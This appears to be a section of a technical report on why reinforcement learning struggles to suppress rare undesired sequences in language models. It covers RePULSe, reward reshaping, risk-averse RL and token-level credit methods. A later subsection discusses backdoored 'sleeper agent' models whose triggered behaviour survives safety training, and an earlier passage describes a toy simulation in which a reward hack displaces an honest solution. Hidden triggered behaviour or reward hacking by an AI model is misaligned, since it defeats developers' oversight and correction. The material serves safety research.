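The two large gains came where DPO and DDRO had damaged Mistral-7B, and calibration restored it to the level that SimPO reached without calibration. Calibration had almost no effect on runs where training had not damaged the model. The benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so they do not show whether calibration removes unwanted text with fewer side effects. The experiments also did not include reinforcement learning.

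The band also narrows as the two responses become more alike. With the same gradient lengths but a similarity of 0.99, it runs only from 1.485 to 1.515, and ordinary variation between batches could easily push the ratio out of it. Two answers that differ only in the sentence "It's not a course, it's a journey" may well be this similar. Calibration changes the weight of each answer as a whole, so it cannot direct the penalty to the sentence where they differ.

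## Why suppression slows as the sequence becomes rare

A policy gradient lowers the probability only of outputs the model has just sampled, so it penalizes an undesired sequence less often as the sequence becomes rarer. This would happen even if every update targeted the right token and left good text unaffected.

### Each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long

Suppose the model chooses between the undesired sequence and one alternative, and a single logit $z$ sets the probability $p$ of the undesired sequence. The sequence earns −1 and the alternative earns 0, so the expected reward is $-p$. The policy gradient then moves the logit at the rate $-p(1-p)$. Since a small change in the logit changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much,

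$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps times the step size. One factor of $p$ reflects how often the model writes the sequence. The other comes from softmax, because lowering the logit by a given amount removes a fixed proportion of a small probability, which is a small amount. When $p$ is small, the solution is roughly $p=1/t$.

The table gives exact times for a sequence that starts at 50% probability. Like the other worked examples in this section, it was calculated for this report.

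| Probability reached | Time since the start | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 13 |
| 1% | 108 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 905 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 9,005 |

Reducing the sequence's probability from 1% to 0.01% takes about 92 times as long as reducing it from 50% to 1%. This slowdown matters most for dangerous text, where the target probability is close to zero.

The probability $P$ of a sequence of several tokens follows the same law. With separate logits for each context, as in the section on how the penalty is divided, $P$ changes at the rate $-P^2\sum_t(1-p_t)^2$. The sum cannot exceed the number of tokens, so extra tokens can speed up the decline by at most a constant factor.

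Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved a general version in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). They assumed a separate logit for every action in every situation and an exact gradient, with no sampling noise. Under these assumptions, the gap between the current and best possible expected reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. They also proved that this update rule cannot achieve a faster rate.

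*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends both results to any constant step size and gives an adaptive step size that makes the gap shrink exponentially. To offset the slowdown, the step size has to grow as the sequence becomes rarer. In a language model, larger steps would also magnify every other update, including the noise.

### Batches without an example

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, and a rare sequence is usually missing from them. If the model writes it once in 10,000 responses, the chance that a batch of 1,024 contains no example is

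$$(1-0.0001)^{1024}\approx 0.90.$$

Nine updates in ten therefore apply no direct penalty. At one in a million, 99.9% of batches contain no example.

GRPO penalizes the sequence heavily when it does appear. If one response in a group of $G$ contains the sequence and all the others have equal rewards, that response's advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or about −3.9 in a group of 16. The average push against the sequence is therefore $\sqrt{G-1}$ times as large as with RLOO, but this factor is constant, so the sequence's probability still falls as $1/t$.

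Between examples of the sequence, its probability can drift up or down as a side effect of other updates. A post by Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, illustrates the role of chance in a model with three actions. With small batches and large steps, runs from the same starting point ended far apart, depending on which actions the first few batches contained. Larger batches and smaller steps kept the runs closer to the path of the exact gradient.

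Rarity also slows the growth of behaviour that the reward favours. In another simulation, one action represented an honest solution that works on 80% of tasks, and another a hack that always earns the reward. When the hack started out rare, training with the exact gradient first moved the policy to the honest solution and eventually to the hack. Geodesic warns that such toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way. Still, the result suggests that if the rest of the reward favours a habit, making the habit rare may only postpone its return.

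### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already shown that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the model's responses all earn nearly the same reward. If $V(x)$ is the expected reward for prompt $x$, then

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\operatorname{STD}[r(x,y)]^{2/3},$$

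where $L$ is the length of the response, STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses, and $\gamma$ limits how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights.

For a sequence that earns −1 while everything else earns 0, the reward's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The theorem's bound then falls roughly as the cube root of $p$, which is enough to show that the gradient vanishes, but the gradient in the two-way choice falls faster, in proportion to $p$.

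The researchers focused mainly on the opposite case, in which nearly all of a model's responses to a prompt are equally bad. The theorem covers both cases because it depends only on the spread of rewards. In their experiments with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base, three of seven datasets contained many prompts with low average reward and almost no spread. Reinforcement learning barely improved the responses to those prompts.

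Common adjustments to training do not remove the problem. PPO has the same bound at the start of each iteration, before its clipping takes effect. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus were also not enough.

A short phase of supervised fine-tuning worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. The supervised examples supplied good responses that the model rarely wrote by itself. Suppression instead requires examples of bad responses that the model rarely writes.

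### The floor set by a KL penalty

Even unlimited training with perfect gradients would not bring the probability to zero if the objective includes a KL penalty. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of this penalty and $D$ the difference in reward between the alternative and the undesired sequence. In the two-way choice, the optimum described earlier gives the sequence a probability $p^*$ that satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-D/\lambda},$$

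where $p_0$ is the probability under the original model. With $D=4$ and $\lambda=1$, training can reduce the odds by a factor of about 55. A sequence that starts at 1% then levels off at about 0.018%, or one in 5,400. Reducing the odds a million times would require $D/\lambda$ to be about 13.8.

The penalty also changes how training approaches this floor. Mei and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus, which resembles a KL penalty, makes convergence exponential. In the two-way choice, the remaining distance to the floor also eventually shrinks exponentially, but at a rate proportional to $\lambda p^*(1-p^*)$, so a low floor still takes a long time to reach.

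Zhao and colleagues point out that, among the models with the highest average return (the reward minus the KL penalty), one has the lowest probability of bad output. Any model that goes below this floor must have a lower return. Near the end of training, methods can therefore differ only in how much return they give up for each further reduction in that probability.

### A second model that looks for bad responses

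To get around the shortage of examples, Zhao and colleagues train a second language model, called the proposal, to write the responses that the main model should avoid. They presented this method, RePULSe, at the NeurIPS conference in Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper. The proposal learns to imitate a target distribution

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto p_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}.$$

The target gives more weight to responses that have a low reward but are still relatively likely under the main model. It changes as the main model learns, so the search moves on to whatever bad output remains most likely. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much extra weight low-reward responses get, and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

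To see the effect, suppose that $\beta$ times the reward gap is 10. The exponential then makes the bad sequence about 22,000 times as likely relative to the alternative:

| Probability under the main model | Probability under the target |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 69% |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% |

Each training step works as follows:

1. The proposal, which can start as a copy of the main model, writes several responses to each prompt.
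2. Each response receives a weight proportional to $p_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}/q(y\mid x)$, where $q$ is its probability under the proposal. The weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the target.
3. The weighted responses train the proposal to match the target more closely. The training objective heavily penalises a proposal that misses part of the target, which encourages it to find many kinds of bad response.
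4. The main model writes its own responses. An ordinary policy-gradient update on them is combined with a penalty on the weighted responses from the proposal.

With $b$ as the baseline, the main model's update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[(r-b)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is standard reinforcement learning, which maintains the average reward. The second lowers the log-probability of bad responses, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

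In the two-way choice, the second term pushes the logit down by $\alpha(s-p)$, where $s$ is the sequence's probability under the target. While $s$ is near 1, the push hardly depends on $p$, so each tenfold reduction in $p$ takes about the same time. Suppression slows again once $s$ becomes small, but when $p$ is one in a million, the extra push with $\alpha=0.1$ is still about 2,000 times as strong as the ordinary one. This assumes the proposal matches the target perfectly, which is difficult to achieve.

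Zhao and colleagues also tried applying REINFORCE to the bad responses, with the average reward of those responses as the baseline. This made the least bad ones more likely, and the main model soon learned to write poor responses. They decided against unlikelihood, another common loss, because it weights each token by $p_t/(1-p_t)$ and so penalizes rare tokens only a little.

The method supplies more examples of an undesired sequence, but it penalises whole responses, so each token still receives only part of the penalty.

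### Experiments with RePULSe

The two-token experiment from the first section used DistilGPT2 as the main model and "This man is a" as the only prompt. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The researchers counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a hand-picked list, mostly of swear words. PPO and RLOO quickly reduced the total probability of bad outputs but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower final level, with almost the same average reward.

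By the end of training, the main model often wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor". The proposal typically kept the first word and replaced the second with a vulgar one, producing bad continuations of openings that the main model still used. The repetition came from a quirk of the classifier, which went unchecked because this version had no KL penalty to preserve fluent text.

A weak KL penalty made little difference to the comparison. With a strong penalty (weight 10), RePULSe still had a lower probability of bad output than REINFORCE with a reshaped reward, at a similar average return.

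The next experiments used full prompts and longer responses. The researchers trained on 20,000 prompts, some designed to elicit harmful answers, and tested on others. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a threshold they chose by inspecting examples.

| | SmolLM experiment | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
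| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Bad if the reward is below | −5 | −7 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Test responses per seed | 50,000 | 10,000 |

At each step, RePULSe generates one set of responses from each of its two models. To compare methods at an equal number of samples, the researchers ran the baselines through the prompts four times and RePULSe twice, so its main model received half as many updates. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the share of bad responses in the Llama experiment, and in the SmolLM experiment where bad responses were rarest. Its advantage was larger when the numbers of updates were equal.

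The comparison included a version of RePULSe that drew its bad examples from the main model instead of a trained proposal. The full method beat this version too, so at least part of the gain came from searching for bad responses rather than from penalising them more heavily.

The floor formula suggests that bad output remained for different reasons in the two experiments. In the Llama experiment, a reward gap of 5 allows the odds of a bad response to fall by a factor of only about 12, so the KL penalty may account for much of the remaining bad output. In the SmolLM experiment, the same gap would allow a drop by a factor of about 70 billion, so bad responses probably persisted because training had not yet removed them.

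The researchers also tested a jailbreak called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the prompt, makes a model comply with a harmful request. RePULSe appeared to lower the attack's success rate. However, the test used only ten prompts and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 responses to the altered prompt fell below the reward threshold.

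These results support the idea but provide little evidence about very rare failures. If one response in 10,000 is bad, the Llama test would find one per seed on average. The models are also small. Zhao and colleagues note that the search may become harder with a better-trained model because the proposal would have few bad responses to learn from. The proposal is also a model trained to be harmful, and a capable one would be dangerous if it leaked.

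The equal-sample result also depends on training being close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, RePULSe could beat the baselines after two passes through the prompts but fell far short of baselines that had made four. The researchers expect it to overtake them with enough computation, as it did in the two-token experiment.

### Larger penalties for the worst responses

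A simpler remedy is to reshape the reward so that bad responses cost more. Zhao and colleagues used

$$r'=r-c\,e^{-\beta r},$$

where $c$ sets the size of the extra penalty. It hardly changes a high reward but lowers a poor one steeply. If the proposal in RePULSe were simply the main model, the method would be equivalent on average to this kind of reshaping, with a different $c$ for each prompt.

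Reshaping the reward lowers the floor set by a KL penalty, because it increases the reward gap $D$. With $\lambda=1$, raising $D$ from 4 to 8 increases the largest possible reduction in the sequence's odds from a factor of about 55 to a factor of about 3,000. Reshaping has no effect on batches that don't contain an example of the sequence. If an example appears only once in ten batches, a larger penalty on the sequence makes the resulting update larger but no more frequent.

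In GRPO, reshaping the reward may have no effect. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when one of the $G$ responses is bad and the others have equal rewards, the bad response's advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$ regardless of the size of the penalty. The reshaped reward would help only when other differences in reward also contribute to the standard deviation.

Reshaping the reward with an extra penalty lowers the average return. In the trade-off curves of Zhao and colleagues, REINFORCE with a reshaped reward had a lower average return than RePULSe at the same low rate of bad responses. The size of the drop depends on the strength of the extra penalty and of the KL penalty.

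Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning optimises the worst outcomes instead of the average. A common objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward among the worst fraction $f$ of responses. In the two-way choice with $p<f$, the CVaR is $-p/f$, so its gradient is $1/f$ times the ordinary one. Training on the worst fifth of responses makes the gradient against a rare sequence five times as large, which delays the slowdown without changing its form. To concentrate on a sequence that appears once in 10,000 responses, $f$ would have to be similarly small, and training would discard nearly every sample.

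*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea with PPO. The method first trains on full batches so that the model sees enough good responses to learn from. It then gradually drops the better responses until only the chosen worst fraction remains. The table shows average scores (higher is better) on the test prompts that were hardest to continue in a positive or non-toxic way.

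| Task and model | Standard RL | Risk-averse RL |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Non-toxic comments (Jigsaw), GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Non-toxic text (RealToxicityPrompts), GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Positive film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gains came with slightly worse language modelling. On film reviews, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts sample text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Training on a smaller worst fraction of responses raised perplexity further. The average return per token during training was also lower than with standard reinforcement learning. This lower average may overstate the harm, since Chaudhary and colleagues attribute it to the method deliberately removing high-return responses from each batch.

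The scores average over difficult prompts, so they do not show whether the method reduces rare failures on ordinary ones. The GPT-J result also comes from a single run.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the drawback more directly in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, with the method of Chaudhary and colleagues at several settings of $f$. The next table compares training on the worst 10% of responses with training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. The worst-20% score measures performance in the tail, while the worst-80% score is closer to the average. Higher scores are better.

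| Task and score | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers, worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Harmless answers, worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Non-toxic text, worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Non-toxic text, worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Concentrating on the worst 10% of responses improved the tail in all three tasks. It lowered the broader score only for film reviews, by 0.10, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.25 across five seeds. Any loss in average performance was therefore small or uncertain. But a response in the worst 10% is a thousand times more common than a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

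Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes $f$ as an input, so that users can choose the level of caution when they run it. On film reviews, it scored 0.67 on the worst 20% and 0.90 on the worst 80% at the corresponding settings, roughly matching the better model in each case. Training took about 8% longer than for a model with one fixed level. Choosing the level of caution does not make rare examples easier to find.

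### Sequences that appear only after a trigger

The most extreme case is a backdoor, a sequence that the model writes only after a particular trigger in the prompt. If the training prompts never contain the trigger, the probability of the sequence during training is practically zero, and so the expected push against it is practically zero too, however long training lasts. The behaviour can then weaken only as a side effect of updates on other text.

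RePULSe does not solve this problem by itself, because it only searches for bad responses to the prompts it receives. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that search for prompts that produce bad responses, but those methods would first have to find the trigger or something that works like it.

The best-known experiment on such behaviour is the 2024 "sleeper agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained backdoors into language models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that one kind of trigger was the current year, given in the model's instructions. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial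 training hid the behaviour by making the models better at recognising their triggers.

If the trigger is absent from training, the calculation predicts that the behaviour will survive reinforcement learning. The outcome of adversarial training also makes sense. Penalising the behaviour only where it appears without the trigger encourages the model to distinguish more sharply between the trigger's presence and absence, and leaves the triggered behaviour unpenalised.

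*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that the study sets a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception that arises without anyone intending it, since safety training failed even though the researchers knew about the backdoors. The evidence doesn't establish this, because knowing that a backdoor exists doesn't help a training method that never samples it, and a deliberately trained backdoor may be more or less durable than behaviour that emerges by itself.

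Later work has looked for ways to remove backdoors without sampling the unwanted output under its original trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines whether removing one backdoor weakens others. The researchers trained eight backdoors into their models, each triggered by three random words in sequence. Two of the backdoors produced a simple undesired sequence, a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time and measured the behaviour and internal activations associated with the rest.

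*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a way to exploit such interactions. Developers first add their own backdoor by fine-tuning the model to give a harmless response to a trigger they choose, in the hope of displacing an unknown backdoor. They then make the model unlearn the backdoor they added. In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning removed almost all of the rest.

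Backdoors were harder to remove when several were installed together. With up to four installed at once, fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. But removing one known member of a group also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%). Training can therefore sometimes remove behaviour it never samples, because changes to one backdoor can carry over to another. Eight backdoors still survived, and a developer left with one of them would need its trigger to detect it.

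Other researchers work directly on the network's internals. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) looks for the direction in which a trigger shifts the model's activations and edits the weights to remove it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares tools for detecting backdoors from changes in activations. Neither approach depends on a policy gradient, so it is not weakened in the same way when the sequence rarely appears in normal sampling.

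## Scoring the offending tokens instead of the whole text

Most of the remedies described so far still give a whole response one score. A reward that identifies the offending tokens should do better, and researchers have proposed many. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026. Finer scores can reduce the noise that arises when hundreds of tokens share one score, but they may still penalize the entry token because it does make the bad ending more likely.

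### What a perfect critic would change

In the earlier example, an entry token A is followed either by B, which completes the undesired sequence, or by G, which leads to acceptable text. The model writes A with probability 0.1, and after A it writes B with probability 0.9. The text "A B" gets a reward of −1 and all other text gets 0, so the average reward is −0.09.

Under uniform credit, every token receives the reward of its response minus this average, so A and B each get −0.91. A perfect critic correctly predicts the expected reward at every point, which is −0.09 at the start, −0.9 after A and −1 after "A B". It credits each token with the change in expected reward that the token causes.

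| Token | Uniform credit | Perfect critic |
|---|---|---|
| A in "A B" | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| B in "A B" | −0.91 | −0.10 |
| A in "A G" | +0.09 | −0.81 |
| G in "A G" | +0.09 | +0.90 |
| Unrelated token in any response | −0.91 or +0.09 | 0 |

The critic assigns A a credit of −0.81 even in the acceptable text. Uniform credit rewards A in that text, but only a tenth of the texts that begin with A are acceptable, so its average credit for A is also −0.81. Both methods produce the same expected push, −0.081 on the logit of A and −0.009 on the logit of B.

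The critic removes only the scatter around these averages. Under uniform credit, an unrelated word gets an average of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.29, while the critic gives it exactly 0. A better critic therefore helps if suppression fails because the updates are too noisy, but if the problem is that "not" disappears from harmless sentences, it will make training remove the word more reliably.

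Protecting A requires a different objective, such as one that rewards the benign neighbour "A G". If "A G" earns $g$, the expected push on A is proportional to $-b+(1-b)g$, where $b$ is the probability of B after A. The push is zero when $g=b/(1-b)$, which is 9 in this example. That reward soon becomes too large. Once $b$ falls to 0.5, the expected reward after A is 4, and the model learns to write A whenever it can.

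The other option is to penalize only B and leave A out of the update. With separate logits for each context, the push on B remains −0.009 and the push on A becomes zero. This update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward, because it does not account for A leading to B. But if the developer can locate B, which is difficult, they can raise its penalty without making A rarer. The model would then rarely complete "It's not X, it's Y" but could still write "It's not raining".

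### Length and noise

Long responses make the noise worse, though by less than a common rule suggests. The researcher Eric Jang had said in a podcast that treating each token as a separate action makes reinforcement learning noisier, because variance grows with the square of the length. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, corrected this. If a single reward $R$ arrives at the end, the gradient estimate is $R\sum_t S_t$, where $S_t$ is the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability. It is the same whether one regards the response as one action or as $T$ actions. Its variance is

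$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(R\sum_t S_t\Big)=\sum_t\operatorname{Var}(RS_t)+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(RS_i,RS_j).$$

There are $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so the total variance grows quadratically with $T$ at worst. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and each variance is 1. The total variance is 100 if the terms are uncorrelated, 1,090 if every pair has a correlation of 0.1, and 10,000 if they are all perfectly correlated.

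Rewards given during the response can reduce the variance, because a token cannot influence earlier rewards and so needs credit only for later ones. Jang explains that developers still tend to score whole responses because token rewards are hard to specify. An undesired sequence is often short enough to locate, but crediting each token with later rewards still gives A the penalty for B, because B comes after A.

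### Useless tokens in successful answers

When all tokens share one score, training also reinforces whatever else appears in a successful response. Suppose a model answers a hard question four times, and the only correct answer contains the construction "It's not X, it's Y". The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.2 for the construction, so this response gets 0.8 and the others get 0. GRPO then gives every token in the correct response an advantage of +1.73, including the tokens of the construction, and the advantage would be the same for any penalty below 1. The penalty changes the advantages only if the group contains equally correct answers with and without the construction.

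Outright errors can receive credit in the same way. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in well-scored answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote during its first 50 GRPO updates. Claude marked 1,942 to 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint they examined. In another model, a correct geometry answer contained stray Korean text and the word "Daisy", and GRPO gave these tokens the same advantage as the valid steps, 2.65.

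Their method, Tail-Aware Credit Calibration (TACO), reduces the credit of tokens that are surprisingly rare in context. It takes its scores from the model's own probabilities. If the sampled token had probability $p$ and the model's prediction at that position had entropy $H$, the score simplifies to

$$r=\log\alpha-H-\log p,$$

which is positive when $p<\alpha e^{-H}$. With $\alpha=0.01$, a token is suspect below a probability of 1% if the model was almost certain of something else, but only below about 0.14% if the entropy was 2 nats. When $r$ is positive, TACO multiplies a positive advantage by $1-\lambda(1-e^{-r})$, with $\lambda=0.9$. A token with a probability of 0.1% where the model was almost certain of another keeps 19% of its credit.

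On four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, TACO raised the average score over eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points compared with GRPO. The smallest model scored 28.6 with GRPO, 29.6 with the advantage reweighting of Yang and colleagues, and 31.8 with TACO. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate gave 27.0, so the choice of tokens mattered. Removing all credit from the suspect tokens gave 29.1, which suggests that some of these rare tokens were useful.

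TACO scores tokens by rarity, so it cannot find an undesired sequence made of tokens the model is likely to produce. In the running example, "not" has a probability of 0.2 and the second "it's" 0.95, both far above the threshold. TACO also leaves negative advantages unchanged, so it does not direct a penalty at the offending tokens.

### Rewards for sentences and single tokens

Earlier work used a classifier to place the reward closer to the toxic text. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 large to write less toxic text. After each sentence, they scored the toxicity of the text so far with the classifier Perspective and rewarded the model by how much the sentence had lowered that score. The reward went to the sentence's last token, and PPO's critic spread it over earlier ones.

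*Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced TOLE, a method that rewards each token according to how much it changes a classifier's probability that the text has the desired attribute. TOLE also adds noise to the rewards, while keeping their order roughly the same, to discourage the model from learning the classifier's quirks.

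Both experiments compared the finer reward with PPO trained on a score for the whole text. The table shows the toxicity of the worst sample for each prompt, out of 4 samples in the sentence experiment and 25 in the token experiment, so the two rows are not comparable.

| Finer reward | Untrained model | Whole-text reward | Finer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per sentence | 0.192 | 0.130 | 0.081 |
| Per token | 0.527 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

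The sentence experiment isolates the effect of finer scoring better than the token experiment, in which TOLE trained a small prompt module while PPO updated every weight. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so the two versions have nearly the same objective and differ mainly in when the reward arrives. With sentence rewards, toxicity fell faster, and perplexity ended at 9.8 instead of 11.8, close to the original 9.6. This fits the view that finer scores make training less noisy.

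Whether such a reward penalizes the entry token depends on what the classifier predicts. If it scores only the text so far, "It's not" gets no penalty, and the penalty falls on the words that complete the formula. If it predicts how the finished text will score, it acts as a critic, and the penalty falls on "not". In principle TOLE needs a classifier trained on unfinished texts, but Li and colleagues found that an ordinary one did about as well.

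PPO also complicates Wu and colleagues' approach by passing expected penalties backwards. In a second task, they scored parts of sentences, divided at commas and semicolons. This would split the example into "It's not a course," and "it's a journey". A classifier that recognised the formula would penalise the second part, but once PPO's critic had learned that the formula often follows "It's not", some of the penalty would shift back to "not".

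A classifier that reads the text so far can therefore recognise a fault that exists only in a combination of tokens, if it has been trained to. Neither experiment tested this, and toxicity often comes from individual words. In the second task, human annotators marked the faulty parts of long answers. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence or clause was faulty but seldom on exactly where the fault began and ended, so human labels may be too coarse for single tokens.

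### Using the model as its own teacher

In 2026 several groups began taking token scores from the model under training. The approach is called on-policy self-distillation. The model learns from its own predictions on its own responses, but it makes the two sets of predictions with different information. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the method SDPO works as follows:

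1. The model writes a response to a prompt.
2. A program or a judge supplies feedback, such as an error message. If another attempt succeeded, that attempt can serve as feedback too.
3. The same model reads the prompt and the feedback, then recomputes the probability of each token in the original response. In this role it is the self-teacher, and it writes nothing new.
4. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards the self-teacher's.

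For a possible next token $v$, the resulting advantage is

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{p_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $f$ is the feedback. In one example the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher disagreed with the response at only a few tokens, around the expression that set the end of the range.

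This could work for a fault that lies in a combination of tokens, because the self-teacher's input includes a description of the fault and everything up to the current token. Suppose that, given feedback to avoid the formula, the self-teacher behaves exactly like the original model with every offending response removed. In the example with A, B and G, the probability of A falls from 0.1 to 0.011, and the probability of B after A falls from 0.9 to 0. A becomes rarer only because the texts that continue with B are gone, and the probability of the acceptable text "A G" rises slightly, from 0.010 to 0.011. The perfect critic does not protect "A G" in this way, because it keeps pushing A down for as long as B is likely to follow.

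Distillation can also push harder than an ordinary penalty on a continuation to which the model gives a probability near 1. Suppose the model gives the next token a probability of 0.99, the self-teacher gives it 0.05, and only one other token is possible. A penalty of −1 produces an average push of about 0.01 on the token's logit each time the model reaches this position. SDPO's basic loss, the KL divergence from the model to the self-teacher, produces a push of about 0.07. The divergence from the self-teacher to the model produces a push of 0.94, the difference between the two probabilities. All three methods correct the continuation only when the model reaches it.

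Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. Its average score on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5 before training to 41.8 after GRPO, but only to 42.4 after SDPO. When the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into a single score for each response, the gain shrank but SDPO still beat GRPO. The benefit therefore came partly from the information in the feedback and partly from applying it to particular tokens.

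SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average in the science and tool-use experiments. For one chemistry question, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong answer. The SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. We would expect this if GRPO reinforces filler, but the comparison cannot show that shared credit caused the difference in length.

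The method depends on how well the model uses feedback. It was only slightly better than GRPO on small models, and worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the self-teacher changed freely with the model, accuracy peaked at 36.1% before training diverged, compared with 48.8% for a self-teacher frozen at the start. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the advantages are biased, because these values measure agreement with an informed model instead of an effect on the reward.

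### Feedback tied to a place in the text

The content of the feedback affects how well the scores isolate a fault. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared a step-by-step critique of the model's own reasoning with a reference solution. The critique changed predictions mainly where the reasoning failed. The reference solution put pressure on every token, even in correct steps, because another derivation uses different words. Training with the critique scored 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO.

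This suggests that feedback on a mannerism should point out the offending sentence instead of supplying a rewritten answer. But the feedback doesn't always need to be detailed. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the copy that re-scored a response knew only whether the response was right or wrong. For wrong responses, most of the disagreement still fell on a small fraction of tokens.

The company Cursor used this kind of feedback to train a commercial coding model. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists bad tool calls, confusing explanations and style violations as examples of localized behaviour that is poorly discouraged by a final reward. For a faulty turn in a long session, the developers inserted a short hint into the context and trained the model towards the predictions it made with the hint, in that turn only. The ordinary reward still covered the whole session. Limiting the correction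 to one turn keeps it away from earlier turns, but a turn can still contain many harmless sentences. Cursor reports using the method for coding style and communication but gives no measurements of its effect.

*CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects individual tokens when rewards combine several criteria, such as the items a good medical answer should mention. In more than 25% of samples from training Qwen3-4B on medical questions, GRPO penalised or ignored at least one criterion that some responses met, because those responses scored poorly overall. To find the tokens to protect, CriPO prompts a self-teacher to revise the response so that it no longer meets the criterion, then selects the tokens that the self-teacher gives a probability below 0.1. It removes the penalty on these tokens, or gives them a small positive advantage if no well-scored response meets the criterion.

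Like NTHR, this method protects useful parts of bad responses, but it identifies them using an instruction rather than their similarity to good responses. Combined with a second component that teaches missing behaviour, it improved Qwen3-4B's average score by 3.3 points over GRPO and lengthened training by about 7%.

A developer could reverse the procedure by asking the self-teacher to remove the formula and penalising only the tokens it disfavours. The self-teacher would probably mark only part of the sequence. After "It's not a course, it's a", even a model trying to avoid the formula has to finish the sentence, so "journey" may remain likely. The marked tokens would be those where the model could still have avoided the formula, such as "not" or the second "it's". To avoid penalising "It's not raining", the developer would also have to exclude "not" from the penalty. Xia and colleagues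 did not test this use.

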